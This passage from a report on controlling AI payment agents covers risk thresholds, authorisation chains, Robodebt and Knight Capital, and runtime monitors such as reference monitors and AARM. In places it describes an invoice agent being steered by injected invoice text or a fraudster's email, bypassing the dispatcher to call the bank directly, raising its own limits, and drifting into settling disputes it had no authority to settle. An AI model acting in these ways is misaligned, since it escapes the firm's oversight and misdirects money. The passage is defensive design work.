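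AAEF's assessment worksheet has space for similar details, such as whether a control applies and what evidence the assessor reviewed. It also has a column for residual risk, the risk that remains once the chosen controls are working. The firm can estimate an expected loss of £5,300 a month, made up of £800 from the fifth of large-payment errors that reviewers miss and £4,500 from unreviewed payments. Someone with the authority to decide must then judge whether that loss, plus the small chance of a much larger one, is acceptable.

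### Where grading by risk goes wrong

Risk scores are less objective than they look. Two sensible people could disagree about whether a password reset is reversible, and their answers would put it in different tiers. The scoring rules can also bias the results. Under Canada's instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest score, so a system appears safer when the department knows less about it. Choosing the highest score instead would be more cautious and would give departments a reason to find the answer.

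The quality of a risk score also depends on who assigns it. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the earlier Canadian assessments, and that people involved in the process think quality improves when legal and subject experts take part. Bringing in those experts and publishing the answers makes careless scoring harder to hide. Where possible, a firm should also use measurable quantities, such as the amount of a payment, instead of ratings such as "moderate". Harder cases will still require judgement, but if two people score the same action separately and disagree, the firm learns where to look more closely.

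Any threshold also gives people a reason to stay below it. A supplier could split a £15,000 invoice into three of £5,000, and none would reach a reviewer. A fraudster who knew the firm's limit would ask for £7,400. Organisations can split decisions in a similar way. A credit agency might argue that it only calculates a score, while the lender that relies on the score argues that its own staff make the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD), explains that under the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, generating a score by automated means is itself an automated decision if another organisation's decision depends decisively on it. The ruling is a useful model for the firm because the court looked at what determined the outcome, not at how the parties had divided the work.

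For payments, this means adding up what each supplier receives over a month, as well as checking individual amounts. Random reviews of payments below the threshold also help, because a fraudster cannot be sure of avoiding them. Zagarella recommends watching for requests that need less assurance than similar ones did in the past, which might reveal that someone is manipulating the risk measure. All of these checks will sometimes flag honest suppliers who send frequent invoices, so the firm has to allow staff time to clear false alarms.

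A firm can also adopt many controls without asking what they are for. It might install all 44 of AAEF's controls and still take bank details from invoices, which would let any dishonest supplier redirect a payment. IMDA recommends threat modelling, or working out the specific steps an attacker could take. One method, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through a system to see what it can influence. Here it would show that the text of an invoice can change the account number in the payment, and the firm could fix this by taking account numbers only from the approved supplier file. A review based on the amount alone would not catch this attack, because the amount could be correct.

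Threat models leave out attacks and faults that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to keep some controls for every action, whatever its grade. All four of Canada's levels require legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way to challenge decisions. The firm could similarly record every payment, including the £200 ones, and compare it with the bank's statement.

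## Establishing that an action was authorised

The firm's control requirement for large payments depends on a reviewer's approval, which provides little assurance unless the reviewer had the authority to give it. "Authorised" can mean three things, which people often confuse. Legal power means the law allows the organisation to take the action. Internal delegation means the organisation has given the decision to this person or agent. Technical permission means a system will accept the instruction, usually because it includes a valid password or access token (data that a program presents to a service to gain access).

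| | Legal power | Internal delegation | Technical permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source | Legislation, contracts, the company's constitution | Board resolutions, spending limits, job descriptions | Passwords, keys, access tokens |
| Who settles a doubt | Lawyers, and in the end a court | The board or the manager who delegated | The system's administrator |
| Evidence | The legal provision, and any advice on it | The delegation in force on the day | Access settings and logs |

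Suppose the firm also holds customers' deposits in a trust account and cannot legally spend them on its own bills. The finance director has allowed the agent to pay suppliers only from the operating account, but IT staff gave it a token with access to both accounts. When the operating account runs short, the agent pays a £40,000 invoice from the deposits. The bank's log shows a valid token and a completed transfer. The agent had technical permission, but the firm had no legal power to spend the deposits on its own bills, and nobody had delegated such a payment to the agent. A board member who saw only the log would conclude that the payment was authorised.

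### Robodebt

A government department generally needs a specific law before it can demand money from a citizen, while a private firm rarely needs one before it can pay a bill. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years without such a law.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, whereas the tax records covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process had five steps:

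1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person could not show this, the department demanded repayment of the benefits it attributed to the supposed extra income.

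A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop work to study and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat the student as having hidden A$13,000, and the department would ask for benefits back. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the later royal commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

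The Social Security Act 1991 did not permit this method. A person owed a debt only if they had received a benefit they were not entitled to, and a yearly average could not show what they had earned in a given fortnight. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. The court declared decisions based on averaging invalid where officials had relied solely on the average and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. The declarations did not cover cases where payslips, for example, showed steady pay.

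The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people went without food to repay debts they did not owe, and some took their own lives. The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and paid a further A$112 million to settle the class action. A second settlement followed in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) values it at A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

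A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015, but the royal commission found that the proposal before it did not disclose the use of income averaging, or the Department of Social Services' advice that using averaging to determine entitlement was unlawful. Full disclosure might have stopped the scheme, but it would not have made it lawful, because ministers cannot set aside an Act by approving a budget measure.

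An outside check also failed when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. According to the royal commission, officials had told the Ombudsman that the unfavourable legal advice of 2014 concerned a different proposal, and had withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was false. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

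The Ombudsman's experience suggests that an assessor who hears that lawyers have cleared an automated process should ask for the advice itself, its date, and the instructions the lawyers received. The assessor can then check that the advice covers the process in use, since advice on a different process does not show that this one is authorised.

### The law Australia has not yet passed

In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme was flawed from the outset. Among its 57 recommendations, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider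 a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The government has been slow to regulate automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 Acts that already authorise automated decisions, only some of which contain safeguards. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill to create the promised framework, which she complained still did not exist (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and create a right to review. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support it while working on its own version. The bill-tracking site OPAX records no stage after the day of its introduction (*Automated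 Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

Meanwhile, automation is spreading through separate laws. Santow and Sacher (2026), the first of whom is a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected in June that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would allow automated decisions in a sensitive area with few safeguards. The bill passed in August, amid a dispute over automation that Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?*

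The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel provides for legislative drafting, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The legislation must also name a person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. The guidance distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether someone made reasonable efforts. Agencies should seek advice before automating the second type, because applying fixed criteria may prevent officials from considering each case on its merits.

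### When a letter is not a decision

A computer can also produce something that looks like a decision when nobody has made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer keyed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter to Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. The letter gave a payout figure of about A$839,000 and described it as including the interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later said the letter had gone out in error and he still owed interest.

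Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should give up the interest, so in their view no such decision had been made. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that officials should not be able to disown an apparently official decision by pointing to what someone had been thinking.

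The majority's reasoning prevents every clerical error from committing public money, but it puts the risk on people who have no way of knowing how an agency produced its letter. It could also make automated decisions harder to challenge, because some rights of review exist only where there is a "decision". Monash University's law faculty therefore asked for legislation to ensure that automated and partly automated determinations count as decisions, according to Medianet (2023). The drafters' guidance says Parliament can address this in individual laws by providing that the system's decision counts as the decision of the responsible person.

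Private firms may not have the same protection, because contract law can hold a firm to an agreement made by someone who merely appeared to have its authority. If the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept a disputed bill, the firm may have to pay even though nobody decided to accept it.

### From the finance director to a sub-agent

Within the firm, authority to pay starts with the board and passes to the finance director, who delegates routine payments to the invoice agent. The agent may give part of the work to a sub-agent, a second AI agent with a narrower job. Each handover needs a grant, which is a recorded permission from a party entitled to give it. The grant states who may do what, to what, and until when. Here are two grants that the £40,000 payment could be based on.

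| Part of the grant | Finance director to invoice agent | Invoice agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the holder | One running copy of the invoice agent | One running copy of the sub-agent |
| Principal | The firm, through the finance director | The same |
| Scope | Approved suppliers, operating account only, reviewer's approval above £7,500 | One supplier, same account, £40,000, under the approval already given |
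| Purpose | Settle invoices that match an order | Settle one named invoice |
| Expiry | 31 March | 5 p.m. today |
| Further delegation | One step | None |
| Who can revoke it | Finance director | Finance director or invoice agent |

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, and it has to stay the same each time one system delegates to another. If a sub-agent's request reached a bank labelled only "invoice system", an assessor could not tell whether it was made on behalf of the finance director or a junior clerk.

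Horishita adds the rule that delegated authority may stay the same or narrow, but never widen. If A₁ is the set of actions the agent may take and A₂ is the set it allows the sub-agent, then A₂ ⊆ A₁. An amount limit therefore cannot rise along the chain, and an expiry date cannot move later. In Horishita's example of a breach, a parent agent asks a sub-agent to research suppliers, and the sub-agent gets permission to create purchase orders.

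When a limit applies to total spending, the firm has to check grants of authority together as well as separately. Suppose the agent may spend £40,000 on a job and authorises each of two sub-agents to spend the full amount. Neither sub-agent has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend £80,000. The firm has to divide the budget between them or count their spending towards one running total, capped at £40,000.

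South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way for outsiders to check such grants. They built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A service would receive three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a signed delegation token records that the user has allowed the agent to act within given limits and for a given time. The service can then verify the link between person and agent without relying on the agent's own claim. The scheme gives assessors a useful trail, but the issuer of the user's token still has to check that this person is the finance director, and a valid signature does not prove that the board gave the finance director the power to delegate.

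Standards work is taking a similar approach. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model built mostly from existing protocols. Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one identifier. Its access token identifies both the agent and the person or system for which it acts, and its credentials expire. The language model never receives the credentials, so a malicious invoice cannot cause it to reveal them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, had adopted the draft by September 2026, but it remains a work in progress.

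Identifiers must also not pass from one agent to another. If the firm retired an agent and gave its identifier to a new one, any grant it had forgotten to revoke would apply to the new agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft that applies AIMS to platforms hosting many agents for each customer, prohibits reassigning identifiers.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how a service checks tokens. It can verify a signed token by itself, which is fast, or check with the issuing server that the token is still valid. If the bank interface uses only the first method and tokens last an hour, the agent can keep making payments for up to an hour after the finance director withdraws its permission. The firm makes about 57 payments an hour, worth £48,000 in total, if they are spread over 22 eight-hour working days. Checking with the server before each payment removes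 most of the delay in revocation, but payments then stop whenever the server is down. That seems acceptable for the hundred largest payments.

All this is easier inside one firm. When agents from several organisations work together, no organisation can control the whole system alone, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains. The finance director can cut off the firm's own agent, but needs a supplier's cooperation to stop one the supplier runs.

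### The confused deputy

A chain of narrow grants can still fail if a program uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. A user who lacked permission to write to that file told the compiler to save its debugging output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whether the user was.

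Suppose one agent at the firm answers suppliers' emails but cannot make payments, while the invoice agent can. A fraudster emails to ask the firm to send last month's payment again, to a new account. The email agent passes the request on, and the invoice agent sends the money. The bank interface receives a request from an agent with permission to pay, just as the computer received a request from a compiler with permission to write.

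The usual remedy is to make the request carry the authority of whoever started it. The invoice agent would then have to use the email agent's grant, which includes no payments, so the dispatcher would refuse the request. AIMS supports this with transaction tokens, which carry the original caller's context through a chain of services and work only for a specific transaction. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against tools forwarding the access tokens they receive, because a stolen token could give an attacker wider access.

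This remedy is less effective against prompt injection. When the invoice agent reads an invoice on the finance director's behalf, it has the director's authority for that job, even if a hidden line in the invoice steers it towards a fraudster's account. The firm still needs to get account numbers from its approved supplier file and tie each approval to the number listed there.

### Approving the exact payment

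An approval to pay £40,000 to supplier X is void if the account number changes before the money leaves. Horishita's digital fingerprint guards against this. A change to any other detail that determines the effect of a bank transfer, namely the amount, the currency or the paying account, should also void the approval. Details that don't affect the transfer, such as the wording of an internal note, are better left out of the fingerprint, or staff will have to reapprove payments for trivial reasons.

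Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares two invented emails. The firm's policy is that a person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends either email outside the firm. For the first email, the authorisation server holds a grant that was approved four seconds before delivery and matches the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. For the second, a user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no grant. If the server's records are complete, the second email broke the policy, whatever the user meant by clicking. Under AIMS, too, on-screen confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent should turn them into a grant from the server before it acts. Proving that every email in a month had such a grant is harder, because it also requires evidence that no email is missing from the records.

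Banks in the EU have worked under a similar rule since September 2019, when Delegated Regulation 2018/389 began requiring "dynamic linking" for most remote electronic payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's approval produces a code specific to both, which the bank accepts only once, and any change to the amount or the payee invalidates it. Malware therefore cannot redirect a payment by changing the payee after the customer has approved it. The rules allow exemptions, including one for secure payment systems available only to businesses, so a firm should check whether its own bank connection has this protection.

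Dynamic linking protects whatever payment the payer approved, even a mistaken one. If the screen already shows a fraudster's account number and the payer accepts it, the code will match the fraudulent payment. A matching code does not show whether the payer understood the request.

The rule for payments approved as a batch also has a gap, because it requires the code to match the total and the specified payees but does not mention the amount for each payee. If a fault after approval moved every amount one place down the list, and the last amount to the first supplier, the total and the payees would be unchanged, but almost every supplier would receive the wrong sum. A firm that pays 9,000 small invoices in batches should take the fingerprint of the whole payment file, so that the fingerprint no longer matches after any such change.

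Agent payments need a further step, because the person may not be present when the agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. In the original design, a user who was present signed a cart mandate for the exact goods and price, while a user who would be away signed an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent could then buy anything that met those conditions.

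A cart mandate works much like dynamic linking. An intent mandate covers a class of future purchases, so someone or something must still check that each purchase falls within it. If the finance director signed an intent mandate for "approved suppliers, up to £7,500 each, until 31 March", a £5,000 payment to an approved supplier would comply even if the invoice were a duplicate. Mandates make it much harder for anyone to deny or alter what they signed, which matters when a customer, a shop and a bank disagree. They don't ensure that the terms are sensible or show that the signer had the power to commit the firm.

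### Vague instructions and long tasks

Signed tokens work best when the permission is precise, but people seldom give precise instructions. "Pay the usual suppliers and sort out anything urgent" leaves the agent to decide which suppliers are usual, what is urgent and whether sorting something out includes paying for it. AIMS does not resolve this, because Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the agent's "mission" into specific requests for access but leave the method outside their specification.

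South and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn a user's plain-language limits into structured permissions that a machine can enforce and a person can review. For the finance director's instruction, the model might propose the 40 suppliers the firm has paid in each of the past six months, with a cap of £7,500 and an end date of Friday. The finance director can quickly see whether this is too broad or leaves someone out. The model could still misread the instruction, so the permissions should take effect only after the finance director has confirmed them. Some words, such as "urgent", can't be turned into fixed permissions. Whether a payment is urgent may depend on whether a supplier is about to stop deliveries, and the agent should ask about such cases instead of choosing its own meaning.

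An agent's actions can drift from the user's request, even when the request was clear. Horishita calls this "principal context degradation". In Horishita's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to research possible suppliers, and on Thursday the agent sends an external email about a purchase. Every token may still be valid, and each step may follow reasonably from the one before, but the user asked only for research.

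Similarly, suppose the firm's finance director asks the agent to clear a backlog of disputed invoices by the end of the month. The agent gathers the correspondence, proposes a compromise to one supplier and, when the supplier accepts, pays £40,000. A reviewer approves the payment because it matches the agreed settlement. But nobody gave the agent authority to settle disputes, and the reviewer's approval of the payment does not grant that authority retrospectively. An assessor who looked only at the payment would miss the problem, because the account and amount are correct and the approval is valid.

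Short expiry dates help because the agent has to return for a new grant before it has gone far. Separate grants for each type of outside effect also help, because permission to write to a supplier then never includes permission to agree terms. The firm should keep the finance director's original words and show them to the reviewer beside the proposed action. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because, if it is rewritten at every stage, it can change along with the task.

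None of this gives a definite rule for when a task has drifted too far. Horishita raises the problem but offers no test for it, and a program that compared each action with the original request would have to make the same kind of judgement as the agent it was checking. The firm can ask the finance director to make that judgement only at steps that commit it to something new, such as agreeing terms or changing a supplier's details, because asking at every step would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

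## Keeping actions within set limits

A grant limits what the agent may pay, and in the invoice firm the dispatcher is the enforcement point for those limits. Whether the limits hold depends mostly on how the firm builds the dispatcher. Computer scientists worked out the main requirements for an enforcement point in the early 1970s.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that commercial systems could not stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

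- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every request passes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell system of the time failed them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so some requests went unchecked. Treating the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson also warned against relying on such tests, because testers' failure to break in does not show that a system is secure.

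Saltzer and Schroeder set out similar ideas as design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, maintenance and recovery from a crash. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have ended since, as with a revoked token.

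Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what the agent may do rather than what it may not. A good supplier left off the firm's approved list will complain, and the firm will correct the list, but a payment to a fraudster left off a banned list will go through, perhaps unnoticed.

The hardest requirement for the firm to meet is probably that every request passes through the dispatcher. An agent that can run commands on the computer where the firm stores its bank token can call the bank directly. The firm should therefore give the token only to the dispatcher and regularly check its bank statement for payments the dispatcher never handled. It should also keep the limits where the agent cannot edit them, because an agent with access to the dispatcher's settings could raise its own limit.

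### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent asks to pay £40,000 to a supplier at 2:10 p.m.

1. **Request.** The agent names the supplier, the amount and the invoice. The dispatcher treats these as a proposal.
2. **Trusted inputs.** The dispatcher gets the account number from the approved supplier file, the grant from the authorisation server and any approval from the approvals system. It uses its own clock and its own running totals. It takes nothing from the text of the invoice or from the agent's explanation.
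3. **Rule.** The dispatcher compares the payment with every limit that applies.
4. **Outcome.** It allows the payment if every limit is satisfied. It refuses if the payment breaks a limit that no reviewer may waive, such as the approved supplier list. If the payment lacks only a reviewer's approval, it sends the payment for review.

Here the supplier is on the list but the approvals system has no approval for the payment, so the dispatcher holds it. If a reviewer approves it at 2:40, the dispatcher has to repeat the whole check in case anything has changed. A missing input should count as a failed check, so if the supplier file is unavailable, the dispatcher should make no payments until it is back.

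When two payment requests arrive together, the dispatcher has to add the first amount to the running total before it checks the second. Suppose the firm caps unreviewed payments at £60,000 an hour and has already sent £55,000. Two requests for £4,000 each then arrive at the same moment. Either would fit under the cap alone, but together they would bring the total to £63,000.

### Kinds of limit

A firm usually needs several kinds of limit because no single kind covers every case. The firm sets the limit amounts using the kind of risk calculation that produced the £7,500 threshold.

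| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Pay invoices, but never edit suppliers' bank details | Actions outside the agent's job | Bad payments |
| Amount | No unreviewed payment above £7,500 | A large loss from one unreviewed payment | A large bill split into small ones |
| Recipient | Approved suppliers only, at the account on file | Payments to strangers | Duplicate payments to real suppliers |
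| Rate | At most 200 payments an hour | A program stuck in a loop | A few large wrong payments |
| Running total | At most £60,000 an hour in unreviewed payments | Most of the loss from a fault that affects many payments | Slow, steady losses |
| Time window | Payments only during working hours | Losses while nobody is watching | Faults during the day |

The dispatcher can check the type, amount and recipient using the payment itself and the firm's files. To check a rate or running total, it also needs a record of earlier payments, which the firm must protect. If the counter returned to zero whenever the dispatcher restarted, any restart could allow payments beyond the cap.

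### What a cap on the total saves

The fault in the supplier file described earlier would misdirect all 9,000 small payments, or £1.8 million. Now suppose the dispatcher caps unreviewed payments at £60,000 an hour, and staff take two hours to notice the fault and stop the agent:

maximum loss = cap per hour × hours until stopped = £60,000 × 2 = £120,000

That is a fifteenth of the uncapped loss. The calculation is the same whatever caused the fault, so the firm is protected without having to predict how its software will fail.

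In normal use the cap should rarely delay payments. Unreviewed payments come to £4.5 million a month, or about £25,600 an hour over 22 eight-hour days, which is less than half the cap. A firm that prefers to send all its small payments in one run would have to spread them over 30 hours. A cap of £30,000 would halve the maximum loss, but legitimate payments would often have to wait because the cap would be so close to the average.

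The calculation is weak because it assumes that staff will stop the fault within two hours. If the fault began on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday, the agent could send the whole £1.8 million in 30 hours without ever exceeding the cap. A time window or a daily cap would prevent this. The firm also has to apply the hourly cap to any 60-minute period, not to each hour on the clock. If the counter reset on the hour and the fault began at 9:59, the agent could send £60,000 before 10:00, £60,000 before 11:00 and £60,000 before staff stopped it at 11:59, for a loss of £180,000 in two hours.

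### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had set limits by 2012, but the software that sent its orders to the market did not check them, according to the US securities regulator's findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router took customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. This was dangerous because the new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, and because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing it again.

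When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders, and it ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Its main risk screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. The router also had no control comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. For the invoice firm, the equivalent control would be a rule that total payments on an invoice can never exceed its amount.

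Staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. A firm that assumes its staff will stop a fault within two hours should consider that their first attempt may make it worse. An enforced cap would still apply while they tried again.

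Knight was already subject to a rule requiring such limits. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with market access to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous or duplicated, judged individually or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

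The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in several ways. In its own assessment, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

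Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business. Some lack adequate procedures for approving changes to them during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases end. An assessor who finds that the invoice firm has a £60,000 cap should therefore ask who can raise it and what it was at the time of the payment.

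### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot become limits, however well a firm builds its enforcement point. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as showing that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. This means that the sequence of actions alone must show whether the program has complied, and a run that complies overall must have complied at every step.

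In symbols, let P be the set of runs that comply with a policy. P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ σ has a finite opening part τ such that no continuation of τ is in P

In other words, every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. A monitor can then stop the program just before that moment.

The rule "Never pay more than £7,500 unreviewed" qualifies. If the agent breaks it, one payment is the first to do so, and approving that payment later does not undo the breach. The dispatcher can identify that payment before it goes out by checking only its amount and whether it has been approved.

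A dispatcher that approves or refuses each payment cannot enforce the rule "act in the firm's interest". Two identical sequences of payments could be good for the firm in one case and bad in another, depending on what the goods were worth or whether a supplier later went bankrupt. A £5,000 advance that looks foolish today may turn out well in June, so there is no definite moment at which the dispatcher should have refused it. The firm can enforce only substitute rules, such as requiring every invoice to match an order, and has to judge the agent's broader conduct afterwards.

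A monitor cannot always prevent a violation, even when the rule is broken at a definite moment. The rule "Pay every invoice within 30 days" is broken when the deadline passes with an invoice unpaid, but blocking payments will not make the agent pay sooner, and no monitor can stop time from passing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that later research therefore separates actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. *More Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that can suppress a single action or insert new ones without ending the program. Similarly, the dispatcher can hold a payment for review and release it after approval.

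For rules that a monitor can enforce, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, whatever sequence of actions an agent proposes, the part the monitor lets through obeys the contract, meaning the written rules. The proof starts with an empty sequence, which breaks no rule, and the monitor adds an action only if the sequence still complies. The result holds even if a malicious invoice has taken over the model. But it assumes that the monitor works correctly, that it intercepts every relevant effect, and that the contract says what its owner meant. Knight's $2 million limit would not have met the second assumption, because the orders never passed through it.

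The third assumption becomes harder to check as rules multiply. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exceptions. A user of Tether specifies a bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent, and the system looks for either a proof that the rules prevent it or a sequence of actions that leads to it. A language model writes the proof, and the proof checker Lean must accept it. If the invoice firm specified "more than £7,500 paid on one invoice without review" as its bad state, such a search could find that the rules allow two payments of £5,000. It would not find bad states that nobody had specified.

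### AARM and the agent's context

The limits so far treat a payment in much the same way whatever the agent was doing beforehand. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that this misses combinations of actions that are harmless separately. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but sending an email to an outsider just after reading the records could be a leak. AARM is a specification for systems that intercept each action and judge it in the light of the user's request and everything the agent has done since. It sorts actions into four classes:

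- **Forbidden:** the system always refuses, as with deleting the production database.
- **Context-dependent deny:** policy allows the action, but the system refuses if it does not fit the task, as with the email.
- **Context-dependent allow:** policy refuses by default, but the system may allow the action or ask a person if it clearly matches the request. An example is deleting records after the user has asked the agent to clear out old test data.
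- **Context-dependent defer:** the system has too little information, or conflicting information, and suspends the action until it learns more.

The system can allow, refuse, modify or defer an action, or hold it for human approval. If a deferred action reaches its time limit, the system refuses it by default.

Errico describes four places to put the enforcement point, which differ in what the organisation has to control and what is visible from each.

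| Place | What the firm must control | Resistance to bypass | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | The network | High | Tool calls and their values | Misses calls that do not use the gateway's protocol |
| Code inside the agent's software | The agent's code | Medium | The whole conversation and the original request | Misses tools that the agent reaches by another path |
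| Operating system kernel | The host computer | Very high | Files and network connections | Cannot tell what an action means |
| The AI vendor's own system | Only the policy | Depends on the vendor | Whatever the vendor shares | The firm has to trust the vendor |

By Anderson's requirements, a monitor in the kernel is the hardest to bypass. But a payment reaches it only as an encrypted message to the bank, so it cannot check whether the amount is £200 or £40,000. Errico accepts that a kernel monitor cannot meet the specification alone, and recommends it as a backstop. For the invoice firm, the best starting point seems to be a gateway that holds the only bank token, because payments already have a fixed format with an amount and a payee.

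Judging context is the most doubtful part of AARM. One optional measure turns the original request and the proposed action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how far apart they are:

distance = 1 − cosine(request, action)

This might reveal that an agent asked to prepare for a meeting has started reading confidential strategy papers. It would probably miss a fraudulent payment, because "pay this invoice" means almost the same thing whatever the account number. Errico sets no general threshold and leaves each organisation to find its own.

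A guard that is sometimes wrong also has many chances to fail. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses a standard bound that adds up the risk at each step. To guarantee with this bound at most a 1% chance of any unsafe payment among 10,000, the firm would need a guard that lets through an unsafe payment no more than once in a million payments. A simple comparison of two amounts can meet that standard, but a judgement about intent probably cannot.

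Errico's specification reports no measurements of blocked attacks, wrongly refused actions or delay, and leaves testing to those who build such systems. Errico estimates that checking fixed rules takes less than a millisecond and that the distance calculation may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Errico also leaves open whether software can reliably infer intent at all.

### Runtime Assurance Contracts

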